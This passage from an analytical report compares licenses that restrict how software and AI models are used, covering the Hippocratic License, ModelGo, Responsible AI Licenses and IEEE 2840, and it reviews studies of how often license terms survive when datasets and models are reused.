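Most of these clauses go further than a use restriction because they cover the user's conduct in general, not only what it does with the software. A company that used an HL3 program only to print address labels would break the license if it paid women less than men for the same work. The military module bars any organization that conducts military activities. The law enforcement module bars anyone who sells goods or services to a police agency, which on its wording includes a bakery that supplies a police canteen. The board module requires a company with a board to give 30% of the board seats to workers who earn no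 more than twice as much as the company's lowest-paid worker.

The surveillance module is narrower. It covers only government agencies, multinational corporations and those who act for them, so it probably doesn't apply to a shop that searches its own security footage. But the license doesn't define "mass surveillance programs", and the core text separately forbids arbitrary interference with people's privacy.

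Three modules rely on lists that other people maintain: the Carbon Underground 200, the BDS movement's website and US customs orders against goods suspected of involving forced labor. A company can lose its license rights when one of these lists changes, even if the license text stays the same.

A user who breaks the ethical standards has 30 days after notice to correct the violation. The license ends immediately if a court finds a violation. HL3 also requires licensees to accept a duty of care toward people affected by their supply chains, so that victims of an abuse could sue the licensee for negligence. The Organization for Ethical Source acknowledges that no court has tested any of these terms. Corporate Accountability Lab offered adopters free legal advice but not help with lawsuits.

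### Why the modules interact

Other parts of HL3 tie its modules together, although the modules look independent on the builder's website. If a court strikes down an ordinary clause, the rest of the license survives, but if it strikes down anything in the ethical standards, which contain 15 of the 16 modules, the licensee loses all rights in the software. Each module added to those standards therefore gives a company another way to lose its rights, even if it has obeyed every condition.

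The modules also make HL3 projects hard to combine with each other. A developer could follow two sets of bans at once, but HL3's core text requires anyone who shares a derivative work to do so under "this License", and the Copyleft module requires "the exact same conditions". Suppose one library uses the Ecocide and Copyleft modules and another uses Military Activities and Copyleft. A developer can't merge them and publish the result without violating one of the licenses, because each requires the result to carry exactly its own modules. With Copyleft included, the other 15 modules allow 2^15, or 32,768, licenses, and no two of them are compatible.

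The steward could fix this by letting derivatives carry all the bans from both parents. That would keep every restriction and still allow the merger.

### Who rejects it and who uses it

OSI objected within days of the first release. According to It's FOSS, it asked Ehmke on 23 September 2019 to change an introduction that might lead people to think the license was open source. The GNU Project lists version 1.1 as nonfree because it restricts what people can use the software for, which denies what the Free Software Foundation calls freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

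The Organization for Ethical Source agrees that the license breaks the Open Source Definition and says this is deliberate. HL3's core conditions fail points 5 and 6 of the definition even without the optional modules. One adopter replies in Third Bit's *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022) that the GPL also restricts people, but in ways that programmers of the 1980s were comfortable with. This is partly right, but the GPL's conditions mostly concern passing the program on, and they are the same for an army as for a hospital.

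Companies had more practical worries. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) reported that critics found the restrictions hard to comply with. When vcr, a popular tool for software testing, adopted version 2.0 of the Hippocratic License, the code-analysis company SonarSource (2020) advised organizations to consult lawyers, since ambiguous terms could lead them to violate the license unknowingly.

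*Hippocratic License 2.1*, on the package index Libraries.io, lists 195 packages under that version, which predates the modules. The best known are vcr and the mapping library react-leaflet. According to the license's website, it has hundreds of adopters. Use of HL3 is harder to measure, partly because, unlike version 2.1, it has no entry in SPDX, the standard list of license names that software tools rely on. Ecosyste.ms' *The Organization for Ethical Source* shows that the HL3 repository has 48 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users leave on projects they like, and was last changed in August 2025. The steward still lists HL3 as its modular license in 2026.

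### ModelGo's five options

ModelGo has far fewer options. Moming Duan, then a researcher at the National University of Singapore, designed the licenses with colleagues in response to the mismatched licenses his group had found on models, and had a law firm, Rajah & Tann, draft them. The National University of Singapore's *ModelGo License* page describes the options in version 2.0:

- Attribution (BY): users must credit the developer and keep the license and notices.
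- Noncommercial (NC): users may run and share the model, its derivatives and its output only for noncommercial purposes.
- No derivatives (ND): users may not distribute modified versions or generated content.
- Responsible use (RAI): users must follow a set of responsible-use terms.
- Share-alike (SA): shared copies and derivatives must be open source, and derivatives must carry the same license.

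Five yes-or-no options allow 32 combinations, but the university offers eight licenses. Version 1.0 had nine, with an open source option (OS) in place of SA. One of the nine, MG0, contains no options, and the other eight all require attribution. Each of those eight either includes or omits NC and adds at most one of ND, RAI and OS, which gives 2 × 4 = 8.

Some of the missing combinations, such as ND with OS, would make no sense, but others would. No license in version 1.0 combines RAI with OS, so a developer can't both forbid harmful uses and require that improved versions stay open. The medical lab could choose RAI and get the standard terms, but no option lets it add its ban on denying insurance coverage. For models, only the RAIL generator lets developers choose individual restrictions.

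### What counts as a derivative

A software license usually reaches a new program if it contains some of the old one. This test works poorly for models, because people can copy what a model does without copying any of its weights. Duan and colleagues, in the paper about their license-checking program, sort the ways of reusing a model by how much of it ends up in the result:

| Action | How much of the original the result contains |
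|---|---|
| Combine | All of it, unchanged |
| Modify | A large part, and the change can be undone |
| Amalgamate | Parts that nobody can separate again |
| Train | The same structure, but perhaps very little of the content |
| Distill | None, but the result behaves similarly |
| Generate | None, and the result may behave differently |

Fine-tuning often falls under "modify", and averaging the weights of two models falls under "amalgamate". The GPL and Creative Commons licenses can plausibly cover the upper rows, but they barely apply to distilled models or generated text. They also have few terms for models that run as online services, which is how most people use models.

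Duan and colleagues tested their own licenses on the same kind of workflow that had exposed gaps in the AGPL and CC BY-NC-SA. When they sold an unmodified model as an online service under MG-BY-OS, the program warned that the seller must disclose the source code. When they sold only the text that a model generated under MG-BY-NC, it reported a breach. ModelGo restricts the sale of the text without controlling its license, so a user can publish the text under other terms but can't sell it.

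The same group wrote the licenses and the program's rules, so the test shows what the group meant the licenses to cover. A court might read them differently. The group also scored licenses for clarity on a scale from 0 to 4. All nine ModelGo licenses got 4, MIT got 1.5 and Apache 2.0 got 2.5. OpenRAIL-M also got 4, so ModelGo's advantage over it is a wider range of choices.

### The review at OSI

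On 10 February 2025, Duan asked an OSI mailing list whether he should submit all nine licenses, given that they shared most of their text (Duan 2025, *Pre-Advice for ModelGo Licenses Review*). He acknowledged that the noncommercial ones clearly broke the Open Source Definition. He had also tried to make MG-BY-OS meet OSI's definition of open source AI by requiring OSI-approved licenses for the accompanying code, but his lawyers had opposed this because the terms might be incompatible. MG-BY-OS therefore covered the weights, code and scripts but not the training data.

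Two days later he submitted MG0, the license without options, for formal review. In the submission, *ModelGo Zero License, Version 2.0* (Duan, 2025), he answered "No" when asked whether any projects used the license. On 13 February he defended the need for new licenses in a reply to two list members. He argued that no license written for models met the Open Source Definition, and that developers could escape the attribution terms of MIT and Apache 2.0 by training a new model on an old one's output. He thought it unfair that Llama 2's license banned such training while companies with closed models could distill open ones without giving credit.

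Reviewers found problems even in MG0, the simplest license. Within a week or so, Duan conceded that some of its clauses probably failed the definition, in a message that OSI board member Pamela Chestek (2025) quoted in the submission thread. He wanted to collect all the comments before revising, because his lawyers might charge for each round. Law students helped with the next version.

The disagreement came to center on output and distillation. In March, *[Resubmission] ModelGo Zero License, Version 2.0* (2025) added conditions for people who distribute a model's output as a dataset. Duan (2025), in *[2nd Resubmission] ModelGo Zero License, Version 2.0*, dropped them in June and narrowed the definition of a derivative to materials made to "replicate, approximate, or otherwise achieve" similar behavior, which still covered distilled models. In July, Berkus (2025), in *[2nd Resubmission] ModelGo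 Attribution License, Version 2.0*, apologized on OSI's behalf for the delay and explained that this was "our first open source AI license".

In December a reviewer, Carlo (2025), argued in the same thread that a license might cover attempts to recreate the same expression or data, but not attempts to reach an equivalent result, and Chestek renewed her objections. They had a strong point, since software developers have long been free to write a new program that does the same job as an old one, and open source depends heavily on that freedom.

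Duan then removed distilled models from the definition. He also withdrew the share-alike license, MG-BY-SA, because he could not identify a clear gap for it to fill and because of Carlo's questions about the "preferred form", meaning what counts as a model's source. Only MG0 and the attribution license, MG-BY, remained under review, and they no longer covered distillation, the loophole Duan had given as a reason for writing them.

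In July 2026 Duan complained that the review had been frozen for about two months. Writing for OSI's licensing committee in the same thread, McCoy (2026) announced that the committee had put both licenses on the board's September agenda and asked for final comments before 17 September. That was 19 months after the first submission.

### Whether modules or restrictions kept adoption low

| | Hippocratic License 3.0 | ModelGo 2.0 |
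|---|---|---|
| Optional parts | 16 modules on a fixed core | 5 options |
| Possible licenses | 65,536, if the builder accepts every combination | 8 |
| Restrictions on behavior | Always | Only with RAI |
| Who decides on new options | Organization for Ethical Source and Corporate Accountability Lab | Duan as steward, with lawyers |
| OSI approval | Ruled out by design | Two licenses under review in September 2026 |

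There are few signs of ModelGo on Hugging Face. In Chae and colleagues' sample of the 500 most downloaded models, at most 12 could have a ModelGo license, and most of those probably have other licenses. The project's repository has nine stars, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ModelGo*.

Modules can't be the main reason the Hippocratic License is little used, because version 2.1 had no modules and still reached only 195 packages. ModelGo is also little used, and use restrictions can't be the main reason, because its MG0 and MG-BY licenses have none.

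People also accept restrictions when they badly want the work. Apache's projects used JSON-java for years despite its clause, and many of the most downloaded models have acceptable-use policies. A clause that makes lawyers hesitate is less risky for the owner of a popular model than for the author of an unknown library, which a company can usually replace.

ModelGo's problem is more likely that each of its licenses competes with at least one license that developers already know. MG0 competes with MIT and Apache 2.0, MG-BY-RAI with OpenRAIL-M, and MG-BY-NC with CC BY-NC 4.0. In each case, the network benefits that Kahan and Klausner describe favor the older license. OSI approval might offset those benefits, but OSI's slow review has kept ModelGo from gaining that approval.

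HL3's modules add work for lawyers. A lawyer who has approved one program under Apache 2.0 can approve the next without rereading the license, but with HL3 she has to check the module list of each program her company wants to use.

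## Responsible AI Licenses: what developers chose from a menu of use restrictions

Responsible AI Licenses have spread much further than the Hippocratic License or ModelGo. By January 2024, developers had applied them to 41,700 models on Hugging Face. Since March 2024, a website has let developers assemble their own license from 25 standard restrictions, and its records show which ones they choose.

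### From a proposal to BLOOM and Stable Diffusion

The RAIL initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, published its first licenses in 2018. RAIL offered two templates, one for the source code of an AI system and one for customers who use the finished product.

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) made the case for these licenses in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. Many organizations had written ethical guidelines for AI, but compliance was voluntary, and legislation lagged behind the technology. OpenAI had taken another approach with its language model GPT-2, releasing only a much smaller version. Contractor and colleagues thought licensing was less extreme, because a developer could publish the whole model and still forbid some uses. They accepted that the owner would have to detect violations and be prepared to sue.

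In 2022, BigScience, an open research collaboration, applied the idea to BLOOM, its major multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience (2022) gave BLOOM a license that forbids 13 uses. It explained in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that it restricted uses for which the model's technical limits made it unsuitable, or about which the group had ethical or legal concerns. It drew those concerns from its own ethical charter and from planned laws such as the EU's AI Act.

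People then kept asking whether BLOOM was open and whether they could share their own versions of it. They could, but RAIL decided that the license's name didn't make this clear, so it worked with BigScience on OpenRAIL-M, a general version of the license that anyone can apply to a model. "Open" means that the model is free and that people may relicense it as long as they keep the restrictions, and "M" stands for model. Kyle Mitchell noted that the GPL also grew out of licenses for particular programs, such as the text editor Emacs.

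The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). This license has the same structure as BLOOM's but only 11 restrictions. It leaves out BLOOM's ban on impersonation and its requirement to label machine-generated text. One user had already raised "a serious concern" about the labeling requirement in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, where yjernite invited comments on behalf of BigScience.

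Other projects, including the programming model StarCoder, followed with their own versions. In April 2023 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs one of the field's main conferences, began offering a RAIL to authors whose papers it accepted (AAAI's *RAIL License* (2023)). That version allows only research use.

### How the restrictions pass to the next user

To qualify as a RAIL license, a license must include a flow-down clause that applies at least the same restrictions to every later version of the work.

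Suppose the medical lab fine-tunes BLOOM on its discharge notes and publishes the result. BLOOM's license lets the lab charge for the new model and add its own terms, including the ban on denying insurance coverage. The lab must include the 13 restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs the new model. It must also tell recipients about the restrictions, give them a copy of BLOOM's license and require its users to comply.

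The lab has the same duties if it keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet, because the license counts a hosted service as distribution. The duties also apply to distillation, in which the lab trains a different model on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM. The restrictions do not apply to the code that comes with the model.

This flow-down clause requires less than share-alike. As long as the lab keeps the bans, it can sell its version of BLOOM under a closed commercial license, which the GPL would not allow. Developers can also merge open RAIL models that have different lists of bans, which the Hippocratic License does not allow.

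The lab can add restrictions but can't remove any. One of BLOOM's restrictions bans "medical advice and medical results interpretation", with no exception for hospitals. The lab may break that rule if its summaries explain what a blood test means, and only BigScience could waive it.

Flow-down clauses can also lead to new licenses. The Freedom of Development Project wanted people to be able to use its AI model license for models derived from Stable Diffusion, so it published a separate version, the *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, which adds a list of prohibited uses to match Stable Diffusion's. The project recommends this version only for those models and warns that the list makes it no longer a free software license. Stable Diffusion's license and this one therefore share use restrictions, though their texts otherwise differ.

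Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, found that the license requires each developer to make the restrictions enforceable but leaves unclear who may enforce them and whether anybody has to. He imagines that BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass him. He could not tell whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company that improved the model had to.

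Mitchell thought a stronger license was possible. It could oblige downstream developers to enforce the terms and report suspected violations to the original developer, and give victims the right to sue. He suspected that OpenRAIL-M was partly meant to express concern. That may be unfair, but the license does depend on a series of developers who have little reason to police their own customers, and many of them drop the terms when they re-upload a model.

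### The first study of these licenses

*Position* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examines why developers adopted use restrictions and which ones they chose. It argues for a standard, and several of the researchers belonged to the RAIL initiative.

The researchers interviewed four people for half an hour each: two heads of AI startups, a research scientist and an AI director. All four had released a project under a responsible AI license. They wanted to share their work but worried about misuse, and they found that existing open source licenses did not fit and were hard to change. One interviewee said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another said that ad hoc changes make it difficult to tell one license from the next. Some wanted a tool that would produce a license from a questionnaire. The interviews explain why people adopt such licenses but can't show how common these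 views are, since nobody who had rejected use restrictions took part.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types of restriction. The preprint names the seven licenses. The conference version still gives the number as seven, but its table adds an eighth, for Databricks' model DBRX. Seven of the eight forbid illegal uses, and seven forbid defaming or harassing people. Only four restrict medical advice, and two forbid building military weapons. The eight include the licenses for the language models Llama 2 and Falcon, and Falcon's has the fewest restrictions.

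This is fairly good evidence that licenses from different organizations restrict similar things. The evidence would be stronger if the eight choices had been independent, but the RAIL initiative helped write some of these licenses.

The researchers also counted licenses on Hugging Face. In September 2022, 209 models had a RAIL, about 1% of licensed models. The share rose to 10% in January 2023 and to 24.0% in January 2024, when RAILs covered 41,700 of 174,163 licensed models. Only Apache 2.0 was more common, at 38.1%. If each family of licenses counts as one license, the effective number of licenses is 4.1, about the same as for software on GitHub in 2015.

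The rise in RAILs is weaker evidence of developers' preferences than it seems. Image generators were the most common type of model under a RAIL, which the researchers attribute to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who published a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions, so one group's decision in August 2022 could put a RAIL on thousands of other people's models. RAILs also ranked lower by downloads, behind Apache 2.0, MIT and the Creative Commons licenses.

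The researchers wanted to limit the growing number of licenses without forcing everyone to use the same one. They argued that some variation is justified because the risks depend on the model and its use. An error-prone translation system may be fine for fun but dangerous for medical documents.

The researchers called their solution "standardized customization". Every license would contain a core set of restrictions, and developers could add others from a list sorted by subject, much as Creative Commons lets authors pick options on a web page. They recognized that a long list could produce many licenses and confuse the people choosing and reading them. They also suggested a tool that would scan a project's components and work out which restrictions apply to the whole.

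### What people chose from the menu

RAIL put the license generator online on 13 March 2024 and warned in its announcement that too restrictive a license might hinder adoption. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, analyzed the 308 licenses people had made by 16 May 2025, leaving out obvious tests.

A user of the license generator first chooses whether the work is research-only, open-use or proprietary. She then chooses whether the license covers a model, source code, an application or a combination of these. Every license includes 10 restrictions, and she can add any of 15 more. The generator gives each license a unique identifier and records the version of the template it used, so a reader can check the exact text.

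The percentages below show how many of the 308 licenses include each optional restriction:

| Subject | Banned in every license | Optional bans |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Discriminating against protected groups; use in law enforcement or immigration decisions | Defaming or harassing others (24%); harmful conduct in jobs, credit, housing and other essentials (18%) |
| Disinformation | Deceiving the public; imitating a person without consent; bots that don't identify themselves | Unlabeled machine-generated content (18%); damaging a reputation (18%) |
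| Law | Automated decisions that create binding obligations; automated decisions against a person without disclosure and appeal | Breaking any law (23%) |
| Privacy | Inferring personal information without consent | Bullying or threats (21%); spreading harmful personal information (20%) |
| Health | Medical advice from a system without accreditation | Activities that risk death or injury (14% and 13%, in two versions); medical advice without human checks (14%) |
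| Military | Weapons or warfare | Building weapons (17%); military surveillance (16%) |
| Other | None | Deceiving others, including about the system's dangers (25%); malware (19%); academic dishonesty (17%) |

Research-only licenses were the most common. More than half of the licenses covered models, and nearly half covered source code, which use restrictions had rarely covered before. Users added the most restrictions to models and the fewest to source code.

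The medical lab still wouldn't find its insurance ban on this menu. One mandatory clause would stop an insurer from using the model to refuse claims automatically without an appeal, but the insurer could avoid it by having a clerk confirm each refusal. The optional clause on essential goods and services might cover insurance, though it doesn't mention insurance. The generator's clause on medical advice would suit the lab better than BLOOM's, because the generator's allows accredited systems and supervised use by medical professionals.

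People used the generator to license models that detect whales or count salmon, AMD's small language models and Roblox's 3D model, among others. The count includes every license created, and some may never have been used for a release. If each license covered one model, together they would cover less than half a percent of the use-restricted models on Hugging Face at the time, so the widely used licenses from BigScience, CompVis and Meta mattered far more.

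The generator also cannot stop its users from combining standard terms that contradict each other. ccBT, a small BitTorrent project, describes its software as being under GPL-2.0 plus a RAIL that forbids distribution and derivatives, both of which GPL-2.0 is meant to allow. The project's documentation doesn't name the tool behind its RAIL, but the example shows how a developer without legal advice can make this mistake.

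### Whether the choices converged

McDuff and colleagues' data only partly support their 2025 conclusion that developers were converging on common sets of clauses and that a consensus had formed on the types of restriction needed.

The ten mandatory clauses appear in every license because the generator includes them automatically. Only the optional clauses show what people chose. None appeared in more than 25% of licenses, and the average license contained 2.8 of the 15. The researchers report that about half of the users customized their clauses. If the rest added nothing, half of all the licenses had only the same ten restrictions, and the effective number of different clause lists was at most 4 out of 32,768 possible ones. This high concentration comes from people accepting the default, as JavaScript developers did with the ISC license. The users who did customize made widely varying choices,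 and the researchers describe their chart of optional clauses as showing heterogeneity.

The default also doesn't match what organizations put in their own licenses. Seven of the eight licenses in the 2024 table forbid illegal uses, but this clause was optional in the generator and only 23% of users chose it. Only one of the eight forbids inferring personal information without consent, yet that clause was mandatory in the generator. If its designers had swapped the two clauses, the data would probably show a "consensus" against illegal uses and little interest in forbidding the inference of personal information.

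There are other reasons to be careful with the low numbers. The researchers think developers skipped the clauses on death and injury because it's hard to imagine a text model causing either. Developers may also have skipped clauses that overlap with existing restrictions. A developer whose license already has a mandatory ban on warfare gains little from adding an optional ban on building weapons, and a clause against illegal uses covers what the law already prohibits.

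The researchers also compared the wording of licenses by counting the two-word sequences they share. Some licenses have nearly identical passages, and most share at least 10% of these sequences with at least one other. Ten percent is not much, since legal texts reuse many stock phrases. The researchers' example is a clause on harassment that appears in three licenses:

- BigScience's OpenRAIL-M forbids using a model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".
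- Meta's policy for Llama forbids promoting or facilitating "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying".
- Google's policy for Gemma forbids content that may harm people, including methods of harassment or bullying.

A newspaper that used a model to help write a scathing restaurant review would arguably disparage the chef, which the first license forbids. The review probably wouldn't bully or harass him, so the other two licenses would allow it. A company that uses all three models has to follow the strictest rule or keep track of which model wrote what.

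Developers who restrict uses tend to worry about the same subjects, such as harassment, deception and illegal acts. But their restrictions appear in many different texts, and the evidence doesn't show that they have agreed on exactly what to forbid.

### More models, a smaller share

For the 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of which had a license. Of the licensed models, 61.5% had open source licenses and 12.1% had RAILs, down from 24.0% in January 2024.

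The two studies define RAILs differently, however. The 2024 study counted 3,566 models under the Llama 2 license separately, although that license restricts uses too. A footnote in the 2025 paper explains that it treats all licenses with behavioral-use clauses as RAILs. To compare like with like, the Llama 2 models have to go into the earlier figure:

| | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a license | 174,163 | almost 650,000 |
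| Under a RAIL | 41,700 (24.0%) | not separate |
| Under a RAIL or the Llama 2 license | 45,266 (26.0%) | not separate |
| Under any license with use restrictions | at least 45,266 (26.0%) | about 79,000 (12.1%) |

On this basis, the number of models with use restrictions grew by about three-quarters while the number of licensed models nearly quadrupled. Use-restricted models made up about 7% of the net increase in licensed models. If the 2024 study placed any use-restricted models in its "other" categories, the fall in share was larger than calculated here.

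The footnote may not describe exactly how the researchers counted. Licenses that were neither RAIL nor open source grew from at most a fifth of the total in 2024 to just over a quarter in 2025, and some of that growth might be Llama and Gemma models. If so, the 12.1% covers only licenses with RAIL in their name and should be compared with 24.0%. The share of those licenses would still have halved, but the share of all models with use restrictions could have fallen less.

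McDuff and colleagues describe continued growth, but while the number of models with use restrictions grew, their share fell. They don't explain the fall. Most derivatives take their license terms from a parent model, which produced the earlier rise and could also account for some of the fall. Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi were among the prominent model families without use restrictions in 2025, and every fine-tuned version of these models can also be permissively licensed.

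Chae and colleagues' count from January 2026 is more recent but covers only popular models. Acceptable-use policies applied to 25% of those with a license. That is twice the 2025 share for all licensed models, but the two samples are too different to show a recovery. The restrictions on popular models now come mainly from companies' own documents and much less from RAIL's shared texts.

### An official standard

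The IEEE, an engineering association, has turned the RAIL approach into a formal technical standard, IEEE 2840. It authorized the project in September 2019 and approved the standard in November 2024. Danish Contractor, first author on the 2020 paper, chaired the working group. The standard was published in May 2025, just before McDuff and colleagues collected their data, so it can't have affected their results.

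According to IEEE (2025), a compliant license must include a set of "required clauses", and the licensor may provide "additional clauses". The license must also specify whether it covers applications, models or source code, and define what counts as a derivative work. The standard recommends putting "RAIL" in the license's name, along with letters for the things it covers. The RAIL initiative's 2022 naming scheme also had a letter for data, which the standard leaves out.

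The IEEE standard requires certain bans and lets developers add others. This could help a company's lawyers, who would know that any compliant license contains those bans and would need to check only the additions. But the IEEE does not require developers to follow the standard, and the companies behind the most popular restricted models already had licenses of their own. The 19-page document also costs about €56, whereas the Creative Commons licenses are free to read. That is an odd barrier for a standard that small developers are supposed to follow.

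### Developers who changed their licenses

McDuff and colleagues give three examples of developers who moved between restricted and unrestricted licenses. They think these developers are struggling with the uncertainty that use restrictions create, especially since nobody has standardized the clauses or tested them in court.

Stable Diffusion is the least convincing example. According to the 2025 paper, it began under a RAIL, switched to an open source license and then returned to a RAIL. The paper cites only the original license for this, and the documents from the period don't show the switch to open source. The original license dates from August 2022, and its successor, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), from that November. Stability AI (2023), the company that develops the model, told the US House of Representatives in May 2023 that Stable Diffusion was subject to its "ethical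 use license". The license for a later version, SDXL 1.0, still requires derivatives to carry the same restrictions. The claim may refer to the code, since the original license never applied the restrictions to code.

DeepSeek's change is much clearer. The Chinese developer released its V2 and V3 models under a custom license with use restrictions, and only the code under MIT. Developers sent enough questions about the restrictions that DeepSeek published a list of answers. It then released its reasoning model R1 under MIT "for clear open access", according to its release note, as quoted by a participant in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on OSI's forum. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepSeek also released an improved V3 under MIT in March 2025. In May, McDuff and colleagues still listed V3 as restricted, so two versions of the same model probably had different terms.

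The third example is Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens (words and parts of words) that Ai2 assembled to train its OLMo models. Ai2 released it in August 2023 under one of its ImpACT licenses, whose permissions depend on how risky Ai2 considers the item. Ai2 rated Dolma medium risk, which added conditions on distribution. In April 2024 Ai2 moved it to ODC-BY, a database license that mainly requires attribution.

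Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used Dolma in unexpected ways, such as training multilingual models and predicting what data closed models had been trained on. Their feedback led to the license change, and Ai2 (2024) expected the new license to make work with the dataset "significantly easier". Developers restrict uses partly because they can't foresee what people will do with a release, but in Dolma's case the unforeseen uses included valuable research that the restrictions hindered.

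DeepSeek and Ai2 both cited clarity or convenience when they dropped their custom terms, and neither said it had stopped worrying about misuse. Google has since dropped its custom terms too, with Gemma 4. A developer can loosen its terms at any time and expect people to welcome the change, but it gains much less by tightening them, because anyone with a copy under the MIT license can keep using and sharing it under that license.

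## What happens to restrictions when models are reused

A developer who restricts a model depends on other people to pass the restrictions on. A flow-down clause requires them to, but few developers check. Four recent studies measured how often license labels stay the same when people reuse datasets and models.

Reuse forms a chain. Someone publishes a dataset, a lab trains a model on it, other developers fine-tune that model, and a programmer builds one of the versions into an application. The datasets and models are mostly on Hugging Face, and the applications that researchers can inspect are mostly on GitHub. Each developer chooses a license label, and the studies compare it with the label from the previous step.

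### From one model to the next

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many records name the model a developer started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. They found 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. In 15% of the pairs, or about 48,000, the child had a different license from its parent.

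License changes mostly ran in one direction. For each pair of the 20 most common licenses, the researchers worked out which way developers usually switched. They then ranked the licenses, from those developers left to those they adopted, in the order that best fit these switches. The ranking matched 94% of the directions. Google's Gemma terms came first, followed by two of Meta's Llama licenses and two licenses from the Stable Diffusion family. MIT was ninth and Apache 2.0 thirteenth. Developers who dropped the Gemma terms most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma terms required anyone who shared a derivative to pass on a copy of them, including the list of banned uses.

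The ordering doesn't run consistently from restrictive to permissive. The plain OpenRAIL label comes sixteenth, after Apache 2.0, so some developers probably add restrictions to permissive models. The ordering also shows the direction of license changes but not how often they happen, so it can't show what share of Gemma derivatives lost the Gemma terms. The 85% figure for pairs with matching licenses doesn't give that share either, because MIT and Apache 2.0 make up over 60% of all reported licenses, and developers who start from one of those have little reason to change it.

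Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of lawsuits. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, since a developer who never opened the parent's license wasn't weighing legal risks. A derivative's model card, the page that describes the model, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording shows that software wrote them.

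A model released under a permissive license may still be subject to other terms. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models carry the MIT license but remain subject to the licenses of the models DeepSeek built them on.

### From a model to an application

AI-specific license terms are least likely to carry over when programmers build models into software. For their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues collected the records of 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets. To trace applications, they searched the Python files on GitHub for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They then analyzed the code to confirm that each program loads the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. This left 136,375 projects that use 6,999 models. They used a tool called ScanCode to identify the licenses in each project.

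The researchers could classify both licenses in 362,424 links between a model and an application, and they counted a conflict in 128,568 (35.5%) of them. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific license, such as a RAIL or one of Meta's Llama licenses, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the applications built on such models had an AI-specific license themselves.

The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on whether one rule is correct. Jewitt and colleagues read AI-specific licenses as requiring an application to include the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different license. Two older compatibility tables, which barely cover AI licenses, yield conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of links. The researchers take this as proof that the older tables are inadequate. Without the conflicts that start from an AI-specific license, however, their rate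 would fall to about 5%.

They also built a program that looks for a license the application could have adopted instead. It found one for 86.4% of the conflicts, so most of them involve terms that can be satisfied together. In the remaining cases, a developer would probably have to replace the model.

The table compares how often applications keep a model's type of license with how common that type is among applications overall, because the first rate means little without the second. "Copyleft" here covers licenses such as the GPL, which apply to the whole derived work, and "share-alike" covers weaker ones such as the MPL and CC BY-SA.

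| Type of license | Share of all license labels in the applications | Applications that keep the type of their model |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 6.3% | 25.3% |
| Noncommercial | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| AI-specific | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Applications built on permissively licensed models almost always have permissive licenses too, but the rate would be nearly the same if every programmer ignored the model's license and picked one out of habit. By contrast, applications built on copyleft models are four times as likely to be copyleft as applications in general, though some of that difference may come from groups that put everything they write under the GPL. The rate for AI-specific licenses is only 0.4%, but hardly anyone puts such a license on ordinary code.

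### Whole chains, starting with the data

In *Don't Trust the Label*, published in July 2026, the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced license labels along 232,270 chains from datasets to applications, covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link had no usable license label. For example, the image collection ImageNet-1K declares no license, yet 208 of the 243 models trained on it declare one.

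The researchers checked whether license labels survived from dataset to application in the 87,639 chains with a label at every link. Permissive labels survived in 95.1% of cases, while every type of license with more demanding conditions survived in fewer than 7%. Share-alike labels survived in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%. Of the 4,849 chains that began with Wikipedia's text, which carries both copyleft and share-alike terms, 86 kept both.

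Overall, 37.5% of the fully labeled chains lost at least one type of license. Most of the loss came early:

| Where the chain lost a license type | Share of fully labeled chains |
|---|---|
| Only between dataset and model | 23.9% |
| Only between model and application | 5.5% |
| At both steps | 8.1% |

The law is least settled at the first step, when a developer trains a model on a dataset. Developers often rely on fair use, an American exception that allows some copying without permission, and US courts have reached different results on whether it covers AI training. If training needs no permission, the dataset's conditions never applied to the model, and losing the license label may make no legal difference.

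### Why one audit found 0.4% and the other 4.2%

AI-specific labels passed from model to application in 4.2% of cases in the 2026 study, ten times the rate in the 2025 audit. Jewitt and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the two studies' methods differ in several ways that could produce it.

The 2025 audit included popular models whether or not their developers had disclosed the training data. Each chain in the 2026 study had to start with a dataset, so the study covered only models with a declared dataset, which make up 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face. The two audits therefore covered different sets of restricted models, and developers who document their data may attract users who are more careful about licenses.

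The 2025 audit also counted links, whereas the 2026 study counted chains. Suppose 100 applications each use a different restricted model, and one application keeps the label. The survival rate by application is 1%. But suppose that application's model lists ten training datasets and the other 99 models list one each. Then ten of the 109 chains keep the label, and the rate is about 9%.

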